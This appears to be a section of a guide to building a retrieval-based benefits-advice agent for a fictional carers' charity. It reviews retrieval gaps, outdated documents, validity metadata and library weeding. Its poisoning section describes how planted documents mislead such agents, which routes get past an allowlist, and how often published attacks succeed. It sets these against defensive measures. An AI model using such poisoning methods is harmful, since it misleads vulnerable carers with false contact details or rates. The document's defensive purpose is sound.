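The experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain why scores fall as a collection grows. On a sample of 150 questions, an agent browsing the full set of files found at least one relevant document for only 39%, though it usually answered well when it did. With a keyword search that ranked the whole collection, the same agent found a relevant document for 78% of the questions, and its score rose from 36.9 to 69.4 out of 100. The approved documents had not changed, so removing sources would have been the wrong remedy.

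Even in the smallest collection, keyword search often missed some of the passages needed to answer a question. It found at least one of them for 94.7% of the answerable questions, but all of them for only 56.4%. A carer who asks whether she can claim may need the rule on hours, the rule on earnings and the exception for students. An answer based on only two of these can be wrong even if every citation is correct.

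The Midshire charity should therefore trace each wrong or missing answer to its cause before changing the list of sources. If no approved document has the answer, the selectors need to find one that does. If an approved document has it but the search did not return it, the builder should improve the search. If the right passage reached the model and the answer was still wrong, the problem is in the model or its instructions, and approving another source won't help.

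## What an approved list stops, and what it lets through, when documents are poisoned

The agent's wrong answers so far have come from honest mistakes, but someone can also cause one deliberately with a poisoned document. Suppose a firm that charges for benefits advice wants the Midshire agent to give out the firm's telephone number as the carers' helpline. The firm can do this without access to the charity's model or computers, by getting the agent to retrieve a page with that number and treat it as accurate.

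### Retrieved and believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two separate conditions for a poisoned document to succeed. It must rank among the few passages that the search gives the model, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer, which it fails to do if the model relies more on another passage. A document that meets only the first condition can still do harm by pushing genuine evidence out of the model's input (*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, 2026).

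Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. If an attacker targets 100 questions and the system gives the chosen answer to 60 and some other wrong answer to 10, the rate is 60%, because other wrong answers don't count.

Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, when they planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones. Their attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model sees only the few texts that the search returns. The choice of model probably mattered more. Zou and colleagues used PaLM 2, which Google later withdrew. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) repeated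 the attack with GPT-4o mini on 100 questions, and it succeeded 62% of the time.

High attack success rates are less surprising when planted documents crowd out genuine ones. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reads five passages per question, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page, attacks succeeded 33% of the time with one planted document per question and 88% with five. With five, the model may have had no genuine passages to read.

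### One document can be enough

Getting five documents into a curated corpus is harder than getting one in, so single-document attacks are the more relevant test. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 48.2% of the time when Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, limited it to one document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore went too far in arguing that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. That paper also introduced an attack that needs just one planted text.

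Qian's own attack did better. In a collection of 361,000 Wikipedia passages, the planted document appeared among the top ten results for 84.6% of questions. Across four models, the attack succeeded on 48.6% to 57.5% of questions, with the highest rate on Llama 2 7B. These success rates probably overstate the effect of the false claim, because when Qian tried documents without it, the AI judge that scored the answers still counted 21.3% of them as successes.

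The highest single-document rates come from very small collections. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 61% to 91% across three sets of questions and four small models. In the test that produced the 91%, the collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones. No charity would run a corpus in which almost half the documents were false, so the result is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against a real service.

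Many systems already get some protection from a reranker, a program that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates before the model sees them. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers on clean documents only, and one of them cut the success rate of an earlier attack from 85.8% to 3.0%. But a defence that stops nearly all of one attack can be much weaker against an attack designed for it. When they designed an attack with rerankers in mind, it succeeded on 72.2% of Natural Questions items with five planted documents and on 58.6% with one. On MS MARCO questions, the attack with one document succeeded only 31.6% of the time.

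All these experiments used old models, most of them small. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models available in early 2025 and found all of them vulnerable, though Claude resisted markedly better than the others. A current model may do better, especially if it can search again when something looks wrong. But it can recognise a false claim only if it already knows the right answer or can find it elsewhere. In about 18% of the failed attacks in Qian's test, the model stuck to a well-established fact it had learned in training, such as the speed of light. Training can't protect a model in this way when the fact is new and local, such as a Midshire support group's new telephone number.

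An agent also writes its own search queries, so a poisoned document aimed at one wording of a question may not come up. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks did worse in conversations, where software rewrote each question based on earlier ones. But rewording alone gives only modest protection, reducing the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack from 72.2% to 63.8%.

### The assumption behind the numbers

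All of these experiments assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection, which is the step an allowlist restricts. Lu and colleagues state that whether a real service would let an attacker do this is outside the scope of their work. A success rate of 57.5% applies only to documents that get in, so if approval kept out 99 of every 100 poisoned documents, the attacker's overall rate would fall to about 0.6%. None of the experiments measured how many a selector would keep out.

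In Qian's study, ten people with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents, and a document counted as flagged if its combined rating for suspiciousness was high enough. By this measure, 14.7% of the documents from the new attack were flagged, compared with 56.7% of those from PoisonedRAG and 7.3% of genuine ones. In a smaller study, reviewers thought 78% of the new attack's passages would probably survive a review like Wikipedia's.

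So a selector who only reads a page will miss most well-written poisoned documents. But Qian asked the reviewers how plausible the text seemed, not whether it was true. The Midshire selector also confirms the publisher in an outside register and telephones to check facts, and neither check depends on how the text reads.

How much approval helps then depends on the route by which a document arrives.

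| Route | Does approval block it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted site | Yes, if software enforces the list | Testing whether redirects get around it |
| Public contributions on a listed site | Only if the approval leaves out the parts where the public can write | Storing only the publisher's own text |
| A listed site that an attacker has broken into | No | Holding back unexpected changes |
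| An approved page that repeats an unapproved one | No | Approving each source only for what it knows first-hand |
| An insider | No | A second person's agreement to each change |

### Unlisted sites: two real cases

Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which AI assistants repeated a claim that the journalist Thomas Germain had made up and posted on his personal site. Few other pages can have discussed the claim, so his page probably had little competition. An enforced allowlist without his site would have stopped the claim, but the Icelandic experiment suggests that a list in the prompt might not have.

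There is also a dispute over how far thin competition explains why chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. It argued that the network publishes in bulk to influence AI models. Alyukov and colleagues replied later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small audit of four chatbots in which only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They attributed much of this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that searches return the network's pages. The two audits used different questions, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

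An allowlist excludes the network's sites whichever explanation is right. But if Alyukov and colleagues are right, bulk publishing matters less than the absence of a reliable page, and an allowlist doesn't supply one. Suppose a rumour spreads in Midshire that Carer's Allowance is about to end. If no approved source mentions it, the agent can only decline to answer, and a carer who asks may turn to a less reliable source. The charity's selectors should therefore treat a sudden run of questions about a rumour as a sign of a gap to fill, even if the agent has handled each one correctly.

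### Routes through approved sources

Many people would approve Wikipedia as a source, although anyone can edit it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. A builder who includes it could wait several days before loading each new edit, which gives other editors time to reverse a bad one. On sites with their own staff, the risk lies in what the staff don't write, such as the opinion pieces on Vísir. Readers' comments are easier to overlook because they can appear on the same page as an approved article. Software that copies the whole page will copy them too, and once it has cut the text into passages, the model may be unable to distinguish a comment from the article.

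If an attacker breaks into a listed site, approval works in the attacker's favour, because the false text arrives under a trusted name. A live search filter lets the altered page through immediately. A corpus that copies its sources every night takes it in by the next morning. (A lapsed domain that a stranger has bought causes the same problem.)

The Midshire charity can reduce this risk by having its software compare each new copy of a page with the old one. The software would load most changes automatically but hold any change to a telephone number, payment detail or benefit rate until a person has checked it. That person has to compare the change with a source outside the site, such as the telephone number in the charity's own records. There are only 34 support pages, and the carers' centre updates them monthly, so this should take little time. Genuine changes will wait in the same queue,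 so someone needs to clear it quickly when benefit rates change in April.

False claims can also come through honest publishers. A local newspaper might print the advice firm's press release, including its telephone number. The page is genuine and the newspaper is on the list, so the filter, the firewall and the publisher's record all work as intended, but the agent still gives out the wrong number. The best protection is to approve each source only for subjects on which it has first-hand information. The charity would use the carers' centre for the centre's own timetable and GOV.UK for benefit rates, but wouldn't use the newspaper for either.

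Zou and colleagues also note that insiders can plant text in an organisation's private collection. An allowlist doesn't protect against someone who can edit it. The charity can require a second person to approve every change to the list or the corpus, and keep a log that neither person can alter. In a small organisation, the second person might have to be a trustee.

### Why a small corpus may offer less resistance

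A closely controlled corpus should let in fewer poisoned documents, but any that get in may compete with fewer documents on the same subject. If only one page in the Midshire corpus gives the helpline's number, a planted page with a false number has only that page to outrank or contradict.

Qian tested the effect of collection size by adding Wikipedia passages while keeping the number of planted documents the same. As the collection grew 210-fold, from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the attack's success rate fell only from 59.8% to 41.5%. Most of the added passages probably had little to do with any particular question, so they were weak competition for the planted documents.

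Zhang and colleagues instead added strong competition by including more texts that gave the correct answer. In the original collection, the top five results for most questions included only one correct text. The table shows how two attacks, including the single-document attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, performed as the number of correct texts grew.

| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
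|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Single-document attack | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The number of correct passages about a question therefore seems to matter much more than the size of the collection. A collection of 300 pages, four of which explain the earnings limit, might resist a planted document better than a collection of millions of pages in which only one does.

This complicates the earlier advice to refuse duplicate sources and remove near-copies. Extra copies of a page make it harder for a planted page to change the agent's answer, but they also make an error harder to correct if the copied page is wrong. The charity could make an exception for the few facts that would do the most harm if falsified. For the helpline number, it might keep a second page from a different publisher, after checking that the publisher verifies the number independently.

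None of these studies tested the whole trade-off, which would require attacking both a small vetted corpus and a large open one, and counting how many documents got in and how many changed an answer. Lu and colleagues varied the size of a collection from 1,000 to 100,000 documents. Their attack's success changed less with size than that of an older attack, but they ran each test only once and filled the collections with random background documents. A charity can test its own corpus by planting a few harmless false facts in a private copy and asking the agent about them.

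### Defences that read the text

Most defences work by checking the retrieved documents for anything unusual. Xu and colleagues argue that this is poorly suited to newer planted documents, which read fluently and fit in with the rest of the collection. They also found that 31 of 64 attack studies, but only 2 of 56 defence studies, covered attacks with broader aims than changing the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as influencing the answer to any future question on a topic. A defence that tests well may therefore not work as well against an attacker who targets a whole subject.

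A filter can still make known attacks much less successful. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combined several checks on retrieved documents and cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. The filter also removed some genuine evidence, and accuracy on HotpotQA stayed 16 points below its level without an attack. When the attacker adapted to the filter, the success rate on Natural Questions rose to 32%. An extra check reduced it to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

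That extra check compares documents with the model's existing knowledge and removes those that strongly contradict it, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update. This works for settled facts but is risky for a benefits service. If the model learned the £151 earnings limit in training, the check might remove the official page with the current £204 limit, or keep a page with a false figure because the page describes it as new.

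### Defences that use the publisher's record

An allowlist provides reliable information about who published each document, which the text alone can't. This can strengthen several existing defences, starting with those that look for agreement.

The simplest of these is a vote. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a false passage can't affect how it reads the others, and software picks the most common answer. In Qian's test, a vote among five passages reduced the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2%. A vote among ten reduced it to 31.4% but took ten times as long as an ordinary answer.

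An attacker can weaken a defence based on voting across passages by planting more documents. Wei and colleagues tested RobustRAG, which also processes each passage separately before combining the results. On HotpotQA, attacks on it succeeded 22% of the time with one planted document per question and 84% of the time with five.

With publisher records, the software could instead count one vote per publisher, so an attacker who controlled one listed site would have one vote, however many pages they planted there. Neither Qian nor Wei and colleagues tried this. The method would need several publishers to know the answer independently, but only the carers' centre knows its own timetable, and most sites that give the earnings limit have taken it from GOV.UK. Voting by publisher suits questions on which organisations have separate experience, such as how long the council usually takes to arrange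 weekend care.

Wei and colleagues' own defence looks for further evidence instead of counting votes. The model drafts an answer from each passage, then searches again for evidence about each draft, excluding documents it has already used. It weighs that evidence together with what it learned in training. On HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 9% of the time with one planted document and 14% with five. In a separate run with five planted documents, the success rate rose from 20% to 27% when attackers who knew how the filter worked rewrote their documents to pass it.

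These results may overstate how well the defence works, because the models could answer many of the questions without searching. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, got 90% of the Natural Questions items right that way. A model would have no memory of local facts to fall back on, and a second search would find nothing more if the corpus had only one genuine page on the subject. The agent should then name its single source and link to it so that the carer can check.

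Weighting sources by reliability also depends on knowing who published each document. If the ranking software gives GOV.UK more weight than a local newspaper, a false benefit rate in the newspaper is less likely to displace the official one. As with tiers of trust, the software has to apply the weight itself. Weighting makes an attack more effective if the attacker breaks into the most trusted site, so the charity should hold back changes most strictly on the sites it trusts most.

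### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

Some poisoned documents will get past all of this, so the charity also needs a way to find them. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to do this before the model answers. It finds the words in each retrieved document that most influence the model, and raises an alarm if the same words recur in several documents. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions.

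The false alarm rate tripled to 39% in a test on 17 questions for which at least three honest documents supported the correct answer. Seventeen questions are too few for a precise figure, but the increase is easy to explain, because the software detects agreement whether or not it is honest. It would work poorly on a curated corpus, since good sources often agree, and it isn't designed to catch a single planted document.

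Tracing works better when someone already suspects an answer. RAGForensics, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, has a model inspect the documents from which a doubtful answer was generated. In their tests it detected 85% to 99% of the poisoned cases. The Midshire charity could do much of this by hand if its system stores a publisher identifier with every passage and logs which passages the model received for each answer.

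When a carer reports that the helpline number leads to a firm that charges for advice, staff can trace the answer to the passage it used and suspend the source. They can also check everything else from that publisher and search the log for other answers that used the same passage. If the service has no contact details for the carers who received those answers, it can show a correction to everyone who opens the agent over the next few weeks.

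## Outdated documents in an approved collection

An outdated document can pass every check described so far without anyone trying to deceive the agent. Its publisher is reputable, its text is genuine, and it was correct when the selector accepted it. Suppose the Midshire charity had approved a page with the £196 earnings limit in May 2025. The selector would have found that it agreed with GOV.UK. When the limit rose the following April, the software that holds back changes to benefit rates would not have flagged the page, because the page had not changed. Giving trusted publishers more weight could make the problem worse by ranking the old page higher.

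### Correct answers that an old document overturns

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often this kind of document misleads a model that can already answer correctly without it. The paper collects 317 reversals, in which a once-correct answer stopped being correct: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One came from the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

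For each reversal, the researchers wrote a question and two short texts based on dated official sources, one supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer. They first asked the model the question without either text. If it answered correctly, they asked again with the outdated text in its input, and counted a failure if it no longer gave the current answer. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of questions the model answered correctly without retrieval, so it measures harm from retrieval and not the model's ignorance.

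On medical questions, the outdated text, under a neutral heading that gave only the year, overturned 37% of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 30% from Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. A service with a curated corpus needs a similar instruction to keep unapproved claims from the model's memory out of its answers, but that instruction also makes the model more likely to repeat outdated claims from approved documents.

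Under the stronger instruction, rates for four open models ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine, and the larger models were not consistently safer. When the models were given the up-to-date text instead, they followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. They seem to have deferred to whichever text they received.

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every subject without retrieval. One outdated text then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It did better in the other subjects, losing 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, but those samples are small.

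These figures show how much a model relies on a single outdated text. A real service could do better or worse, because the test used very short texts, included no current document alongside them, and didn't let the models search again, as an agent could. The 37% figure comes from only 51 questions and the 30% figure from only 53, all put to small, old models. Another model classified the answers as current, outdated or unclear. Its labels matched people's for 92.5% of a sample of 200 answers, but for only 84% of the sampled answers on platform policy.

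A model is also less able to correct an old document from its training when the change is recent. Without any documents, 12 models correctly answered nearly all questions about 33 long-settled medical reversals, but only 61% to 90% of those about recent ones. The recent questions may have been harder for other reasons. Still, recent changes matter for a carer, whose questions often concern rates that changed a few months ago.

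A model may also follow a document that it would label as outdated. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the medical texts, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded. In a separate test, when told to follow the document, it failed on 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without one. However, its labels were poor evidence of understanding, because it also labelled 39 of the 87 current texts as superseded.

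### Why a date is not enough

The outdated and current texts in that test recommended different things, so differences in their content might have affected the results. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, using 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old rule had ended. They gave each model the same old document, question and pair of possible answers twice, once with a question date before the rule ended and once with a date after it. A model that took the date into account would give the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one.

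The researchers took the share of old answers to questions dated while the rule was valid and subtracted the share to questions dated after it ended. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored the question's date would score 0. They repeated the test with a sentence stating when the document stopped being valid, and again with that information in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
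|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. With a stated end of validity, they did so in 47 to 50. The small models improved much less, so builders who use them can't rely on labels as much.

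With dates alone, a model lacked the fact it needed unless it remembered the change from training, so the poor results don't necessarily mean that the models reasoned badly. Most of the improvement may have come from supplying that fact, which is a job for whoever catalogues the document.

### A record with validity dates

Cataloguers already have fields for identifying outdated documents. The Dublin Core Metadata Initiative (DCMI) maintains a widely used set of terms for describing documents and other resources. Its *Date Valid* term records a document's validity period, and other terms link a document to the one it replaces and the one that replaces it. DCMI (2002) used these links on its own list of terms, which is marked "SUPERSEDED" at the top, with the address of its successor below.

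The charity could use such fields, for example, to record the Department for Work and Pensions' yearly lists of benefit rates. The department published *Benefit and pension rates 2025 to 2026* (2024) in November 2024 and its successor, *Benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* (2025), a year later. The Independent quoted the minister as telling Parliament that most of the new rates would take effect from 6 April 2026. The charity's record for the older list might look like this:

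| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | *Benefit and pension rates 2025 to 2026* |
| Publisher | Link to the authority record for the Department for Work and Pensions |
| Published | 21 November 2024 |
| Applies from | April 2025 |
| Applies until | 5 April 2026 for most rates; record exceptions passage by passage |
| Replaced by | *Benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* |
| Evidence for the end date | Minister's statement to Parliament |
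| Last checked | 5 December 2026, with the selector's name |
| Label sent to the model | "These rates applied until 5 April 2026. Use the 2026–27 list for later dates." |

The last row matters because an end date in a database helps only if software uses it or passes it to the model. The charity should also attach the label to every passage, since the model may receive one line of a long list without its heading. The start and end dates need separate fields in a fixed format so that software can compare them. DCMI's validity field accepts ordinary text, and Knibbe repeated an earlier complaint on a web standards mailing list that the field was impractical.

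The charity needs the link between a document and its replacement as well as their validity dates. In January 2026 the minister Stephen Timms sent the parliamentary libraries a revised table of the 2026–27 rates. In his letter, *Benefit and Pension rates 2026/27* (Timms, 2026), he asked staff to link it to the table deposited in November and treat it as a replacement. Both tables covered the same year, so their validity periods could not have shown which one to use.

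A link also lets a system retrieve a replacement that a search would miss. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asked whether a software security flaw was still unpatched. The notice describing the flaw matched the question well, but the note announcing the fix used different words and ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents, so the system answered that the flaw was unpatched. If the notice's record had linked to that note, the system could have retrieved both.

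Many documents have no known end date when a selector approves them. Benefit rates change on a schedule, but nobody can know in advance when a court will overrule a legal doctrine. When the end date is unknown, the charity can leave it open and record when someone last checked that the document was still current.

### How often a search returns outdated text

Labels would matter less if searches rarely returned outdated passages. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Whenever a fact had changed, software wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search engine covering 219,463 documents, including old versions of articles. The main tests used a sample of 10,000 questions.

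An ordinary keyword search put an outdated passage in the top five results for 88% of questions and a correct one for 87%. Making the search favour recent documents cut the figure for outdated passages to 50%, but it also cut the figure for correct ones to 70%. The old versions were unusually hard to separate from the new ones because the two were so similar, whereas outdated pages on the real web vary more.

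Ouyang and colleagues also measured how outdated passages affect the answers. They gave models one correct passage and two irrelevant ones, and in another test replaced one irrelevant passage with an outdated one. The prompt included the current date, each passage's date, and an instruction to prefer current information.

| Model | Correct answers, no outdated passage | Correct answers, one outdated passage | Wrong answers, no outdated passage | Wrong answers, one outdated passage |
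|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, the models declined to answer. Irrelevant passages did little damage by comparison. With six of them, Llama 3.1 70B still answered 93% of questions correctly. The effect of passage order depended on the model. Putting the newest passage first raised the 70B model's correct answers from 81% to 88% but reduced those of Qwen2.5-7B from 54% to 41%. A builder would have to test the order with the model that the service uses.

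Rerankers may also favour old text. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on 7,316 questions about current facts, each with one right passage and 50 wrong ones. Of the wrong passages that each reranker placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated and the rest were irrelevant. These percentages depend partly on how many outdated passages the test included. Still, many rerankers placed an old passage full of relevant detail above a newer one with the current answer.

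### What happens as a collection degrades

A collection that no one maintains accumulates outdated pages, so the share of bad text also matters. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) simulated this decay with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. An AI model turned each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article, then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, using four kinds of damage at three levels of severity, which produced 182,546 documents in all. The researchers put 700 questions to five models under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers, and retrieved up to five documents per question.

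The kind of damage most similar to being outdated replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one and kept the authoritative tone. The table shows accuracy with no documents, with only clean documents, with the whole collection, and with only documents damaged in this way. The last column is an average over the three levels of severity.

| Model | No documents | Clean only | Whole collection | Wrong-answer documents only |
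|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% | 27.2% |

Every model did worse when given only wrong documents than when given none. The models scored within 1.4 points of one another on clean documents but differed by up to 47 points on damaged ones. A trial with a freshly checked corpus could therefore miss a serious weakness that appears only as pages go out of date. The charity can test for it before launch by giving the agent a private copy of the corpus that contains last year's rates.

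Accuracy held up much better with the whole collection, even though about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged. Not all the damage introduced a wrong answer. Irrelevant filler, for example, lowered accuracy by only about 5 points or less. The models could also often find a clean article among the damaged ones. If a small corpus has only one page on a subject and that page is out of date, the models have no clean article to find.

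Yang, Ma and Du present the results as a way to compare models, not as a forecast of failure rates. A single AI model generated all the errors, and the tested models' training data probably included the exam questions. Genuinely outdated documents might be more likely to mislead a model, because an outdated rate may match what it learned in training instead of conflicting with it as a wrong exam answer does.

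### Ranking by date

The simplest remedy is to rank newer documents higher, which needs only a date for each one. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with one current and two outdated documents per question. Their software gave each document this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions that it replaces something

Recency ran from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, ranking by both similarity and recency reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points, compared with ranking by similarity alone. In law, the share for GPT-4o fell from 70% to 61%. In all four combinations of model and subject, the models still got more than half of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly unaided. Without dates, the results ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 points worse. When the researchers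 supplied incorrect dates, the software never chose the current document.

The formula's results also depend on what else is in the collection. If the documents date from 2016 to 2026, a one-year difference in date counts as much as a 0.1 difference in similarity. Adding one page from 1996 would reduce that to about 0.03, and could put last year's rates back above this year's.

Favouring new documents can also lower the ranking of good older ones. In tests by An and colleagues, one date-weighting method raised a ranking score from 62 to 78 out of 100 on questions about changing facts, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on questions about facts that stay the same. A carefully chosen instruction to the same reranker avoided this loss, scoring 78 on changing facts and 61 on the others. The charity would still have to test for this, since the carers' centre's best advice on lifting someone safely may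 be years old.

### When the newest document is wrong

Even when every document is dated correctly, the newest one can give the wrong answer. The department published the 2026–27 benefit rates on 27 November 2025, more than four months before most of them applied. *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* gives the higher weekly rate of Attendance Allowance, a benefit for older people who need care, as £110.40 for 2025–26 and £114.60 for 2026–27. In January 2026 the correct rate was £110.40, but an agent that preferred the newest list would have answered £114.60. The department had published the previous year's list in late November too, so the same mistake could happen every winter. If each list were labelled with the dates when its rates apply, software could use the older list until 5 April and then switch.

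Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, studied two other ways the newest page can mislead. It may answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the user asked about the whole world, or its publisher may have put a new date on an old claim. The researchers found that nearly all the misleading documents in HoH were older than the correct one, so a model could do well simply by choosing the newest.

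A harder test used 144 questions. GPT-5.4 mini answered 71% correctly when it saw only the right documents and 65% when outdated ones were added. Mixing in pages that answered a different question, most of them newer, lowered accuracy to 56%, and adding redated and fabricated pages as well lowered it to 43%. Ranking pages by both date and relevance gave little or no improvement in most cases. Having a model judge each page for relevance and reliability before answering raised accuracy from 43% to 58% on the full mix, but the same method made a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, perform much worse.

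Models also rely on incorrect dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. A website that updates the date at the top of every page each morning could have a similar effect, so the charity shouldn't accept such a date as evidence that someone has checked the content.

### Labels with gaps

Validity labels avoid these problems only if someone keeps them complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when some are missing. They asked models to check answers that cited 48 internet standards since replaced by newer ones. The models saw the title, date and summary of both the old and new standards. With a correct record of replacements, each model caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah et al. then deleted half the replacements from the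 record, so that it listed 24 of the old standards as "in force".

| Model | Caught with no record | Caught with the links missing | Caught with the links missing and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

So an incomplete record was worse than no record, because the models relied on it over the documents they were given. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the correct flags for three of the four models but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that had been amended but not replaced, up from none before the warning.

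The test covers one narrow kind of document, and 24 cases are too few to rank the models. But it does suggest that the charity's records should never present an empty field to the model as "current". A page that nobody has checked for a replacement should be labeled as unchecked. Where the record is complete, ordinary software can compare the dates and leave out documents that don't apply, so the model never has to decide which ones do.

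The charity should also replace an old page rather than leave it in place and add a correction next to it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) tested such corrections, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. For questions that required two facts, the model used a correction about a third of the time when it was the only one, and less than a tenth of the time when it was among 512 revisions. When a correction named the question, the model used it more than nine times in ten, but it used false ones almost as often. A stronger model would probably do better, but replacing the old text avoids the problem.

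### Removal and questions about the past

Removing an outdated page works with any model and needs no label, and if nothing replaces the page, the agent can decline to answer. Removal is clearly the best choice for a support group's old timetable. But some users need the old rule. If the department asks a carer to repay money from 2024, the carer needs the earnings limit that applied then, and an agent with only current pages might apply today's limit instead.

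Legal texts often become outdated. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of 1,670 Thai legal questions based on decisions from 1949 to 2026, 71% of the questions involved at least one law that had since changed or been repealed. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tested a model on French tax questions about earlier dates. A collection of current texts never supplied the version that applied, because it didn't contain the old versions. Given the right version of the same article, the model answered 99.1% of 209 questions correctly.

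The charity could therefore move old benefit rates to a separate archive instead of deleting them. Software would search the archive only for questions about the past and choose the version that was valid on the date in question. If a carer asks about an overpayment without giving a date, the agent should ask for one before answering.

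## Removing sources: what library weeding teaches

Archiving last year's benefit rates is an easy decision because a newer list replaces them. A page that is old but still right, or right but never used, is harder to decide about. Many American librarians make such decisions with CREW (Continuous Review, Evaluation and Weeding), a method the Texas State Library developed in 1976.

### The CREW formula

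*CREW* (Larson, 2012), the method's manual, gives each subject a formula such as 8/3/MUSTIE. Under this formula, a book becomes a candidate for removal if its latest copyright date is more than 8 years ago, if no one has borrowed it or used it in the library for more than 3 years, or if it has any of the six faults that MUSTIE stands for. The 3-year limit applies only if the library has owned the book for that long. An X in place of a number means that the limit doesn't apply to the subject.

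| Subject | Formula | Larson's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 3/X/MUSTIE | Books are seldom useful after three years |
| Medicine and health | 5/3/MUSTIE | Outdated information can be dangerous |
| Law | 5/2/MUSTIE | Libraries should never keep superseded editions |
| Philosophy | 15/5/MUSTIE | Most books do not become outdated |
| Fiction | X/2/MUSTIE | Borrowing matters more than age |

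Larson calls the numbers rules of thumb, drawn from professional literature and practical experience, and expects libraries to change them. The South Dakota State Library's *Public Librarian's Guide to Weeding* (2026) describes CREW's age ranges as "review points, not automatic discard dates". Larson estimates that libraries can discard about 80% of the items that nobody has borrowed for three years, but still wants a librarian to look at each one.

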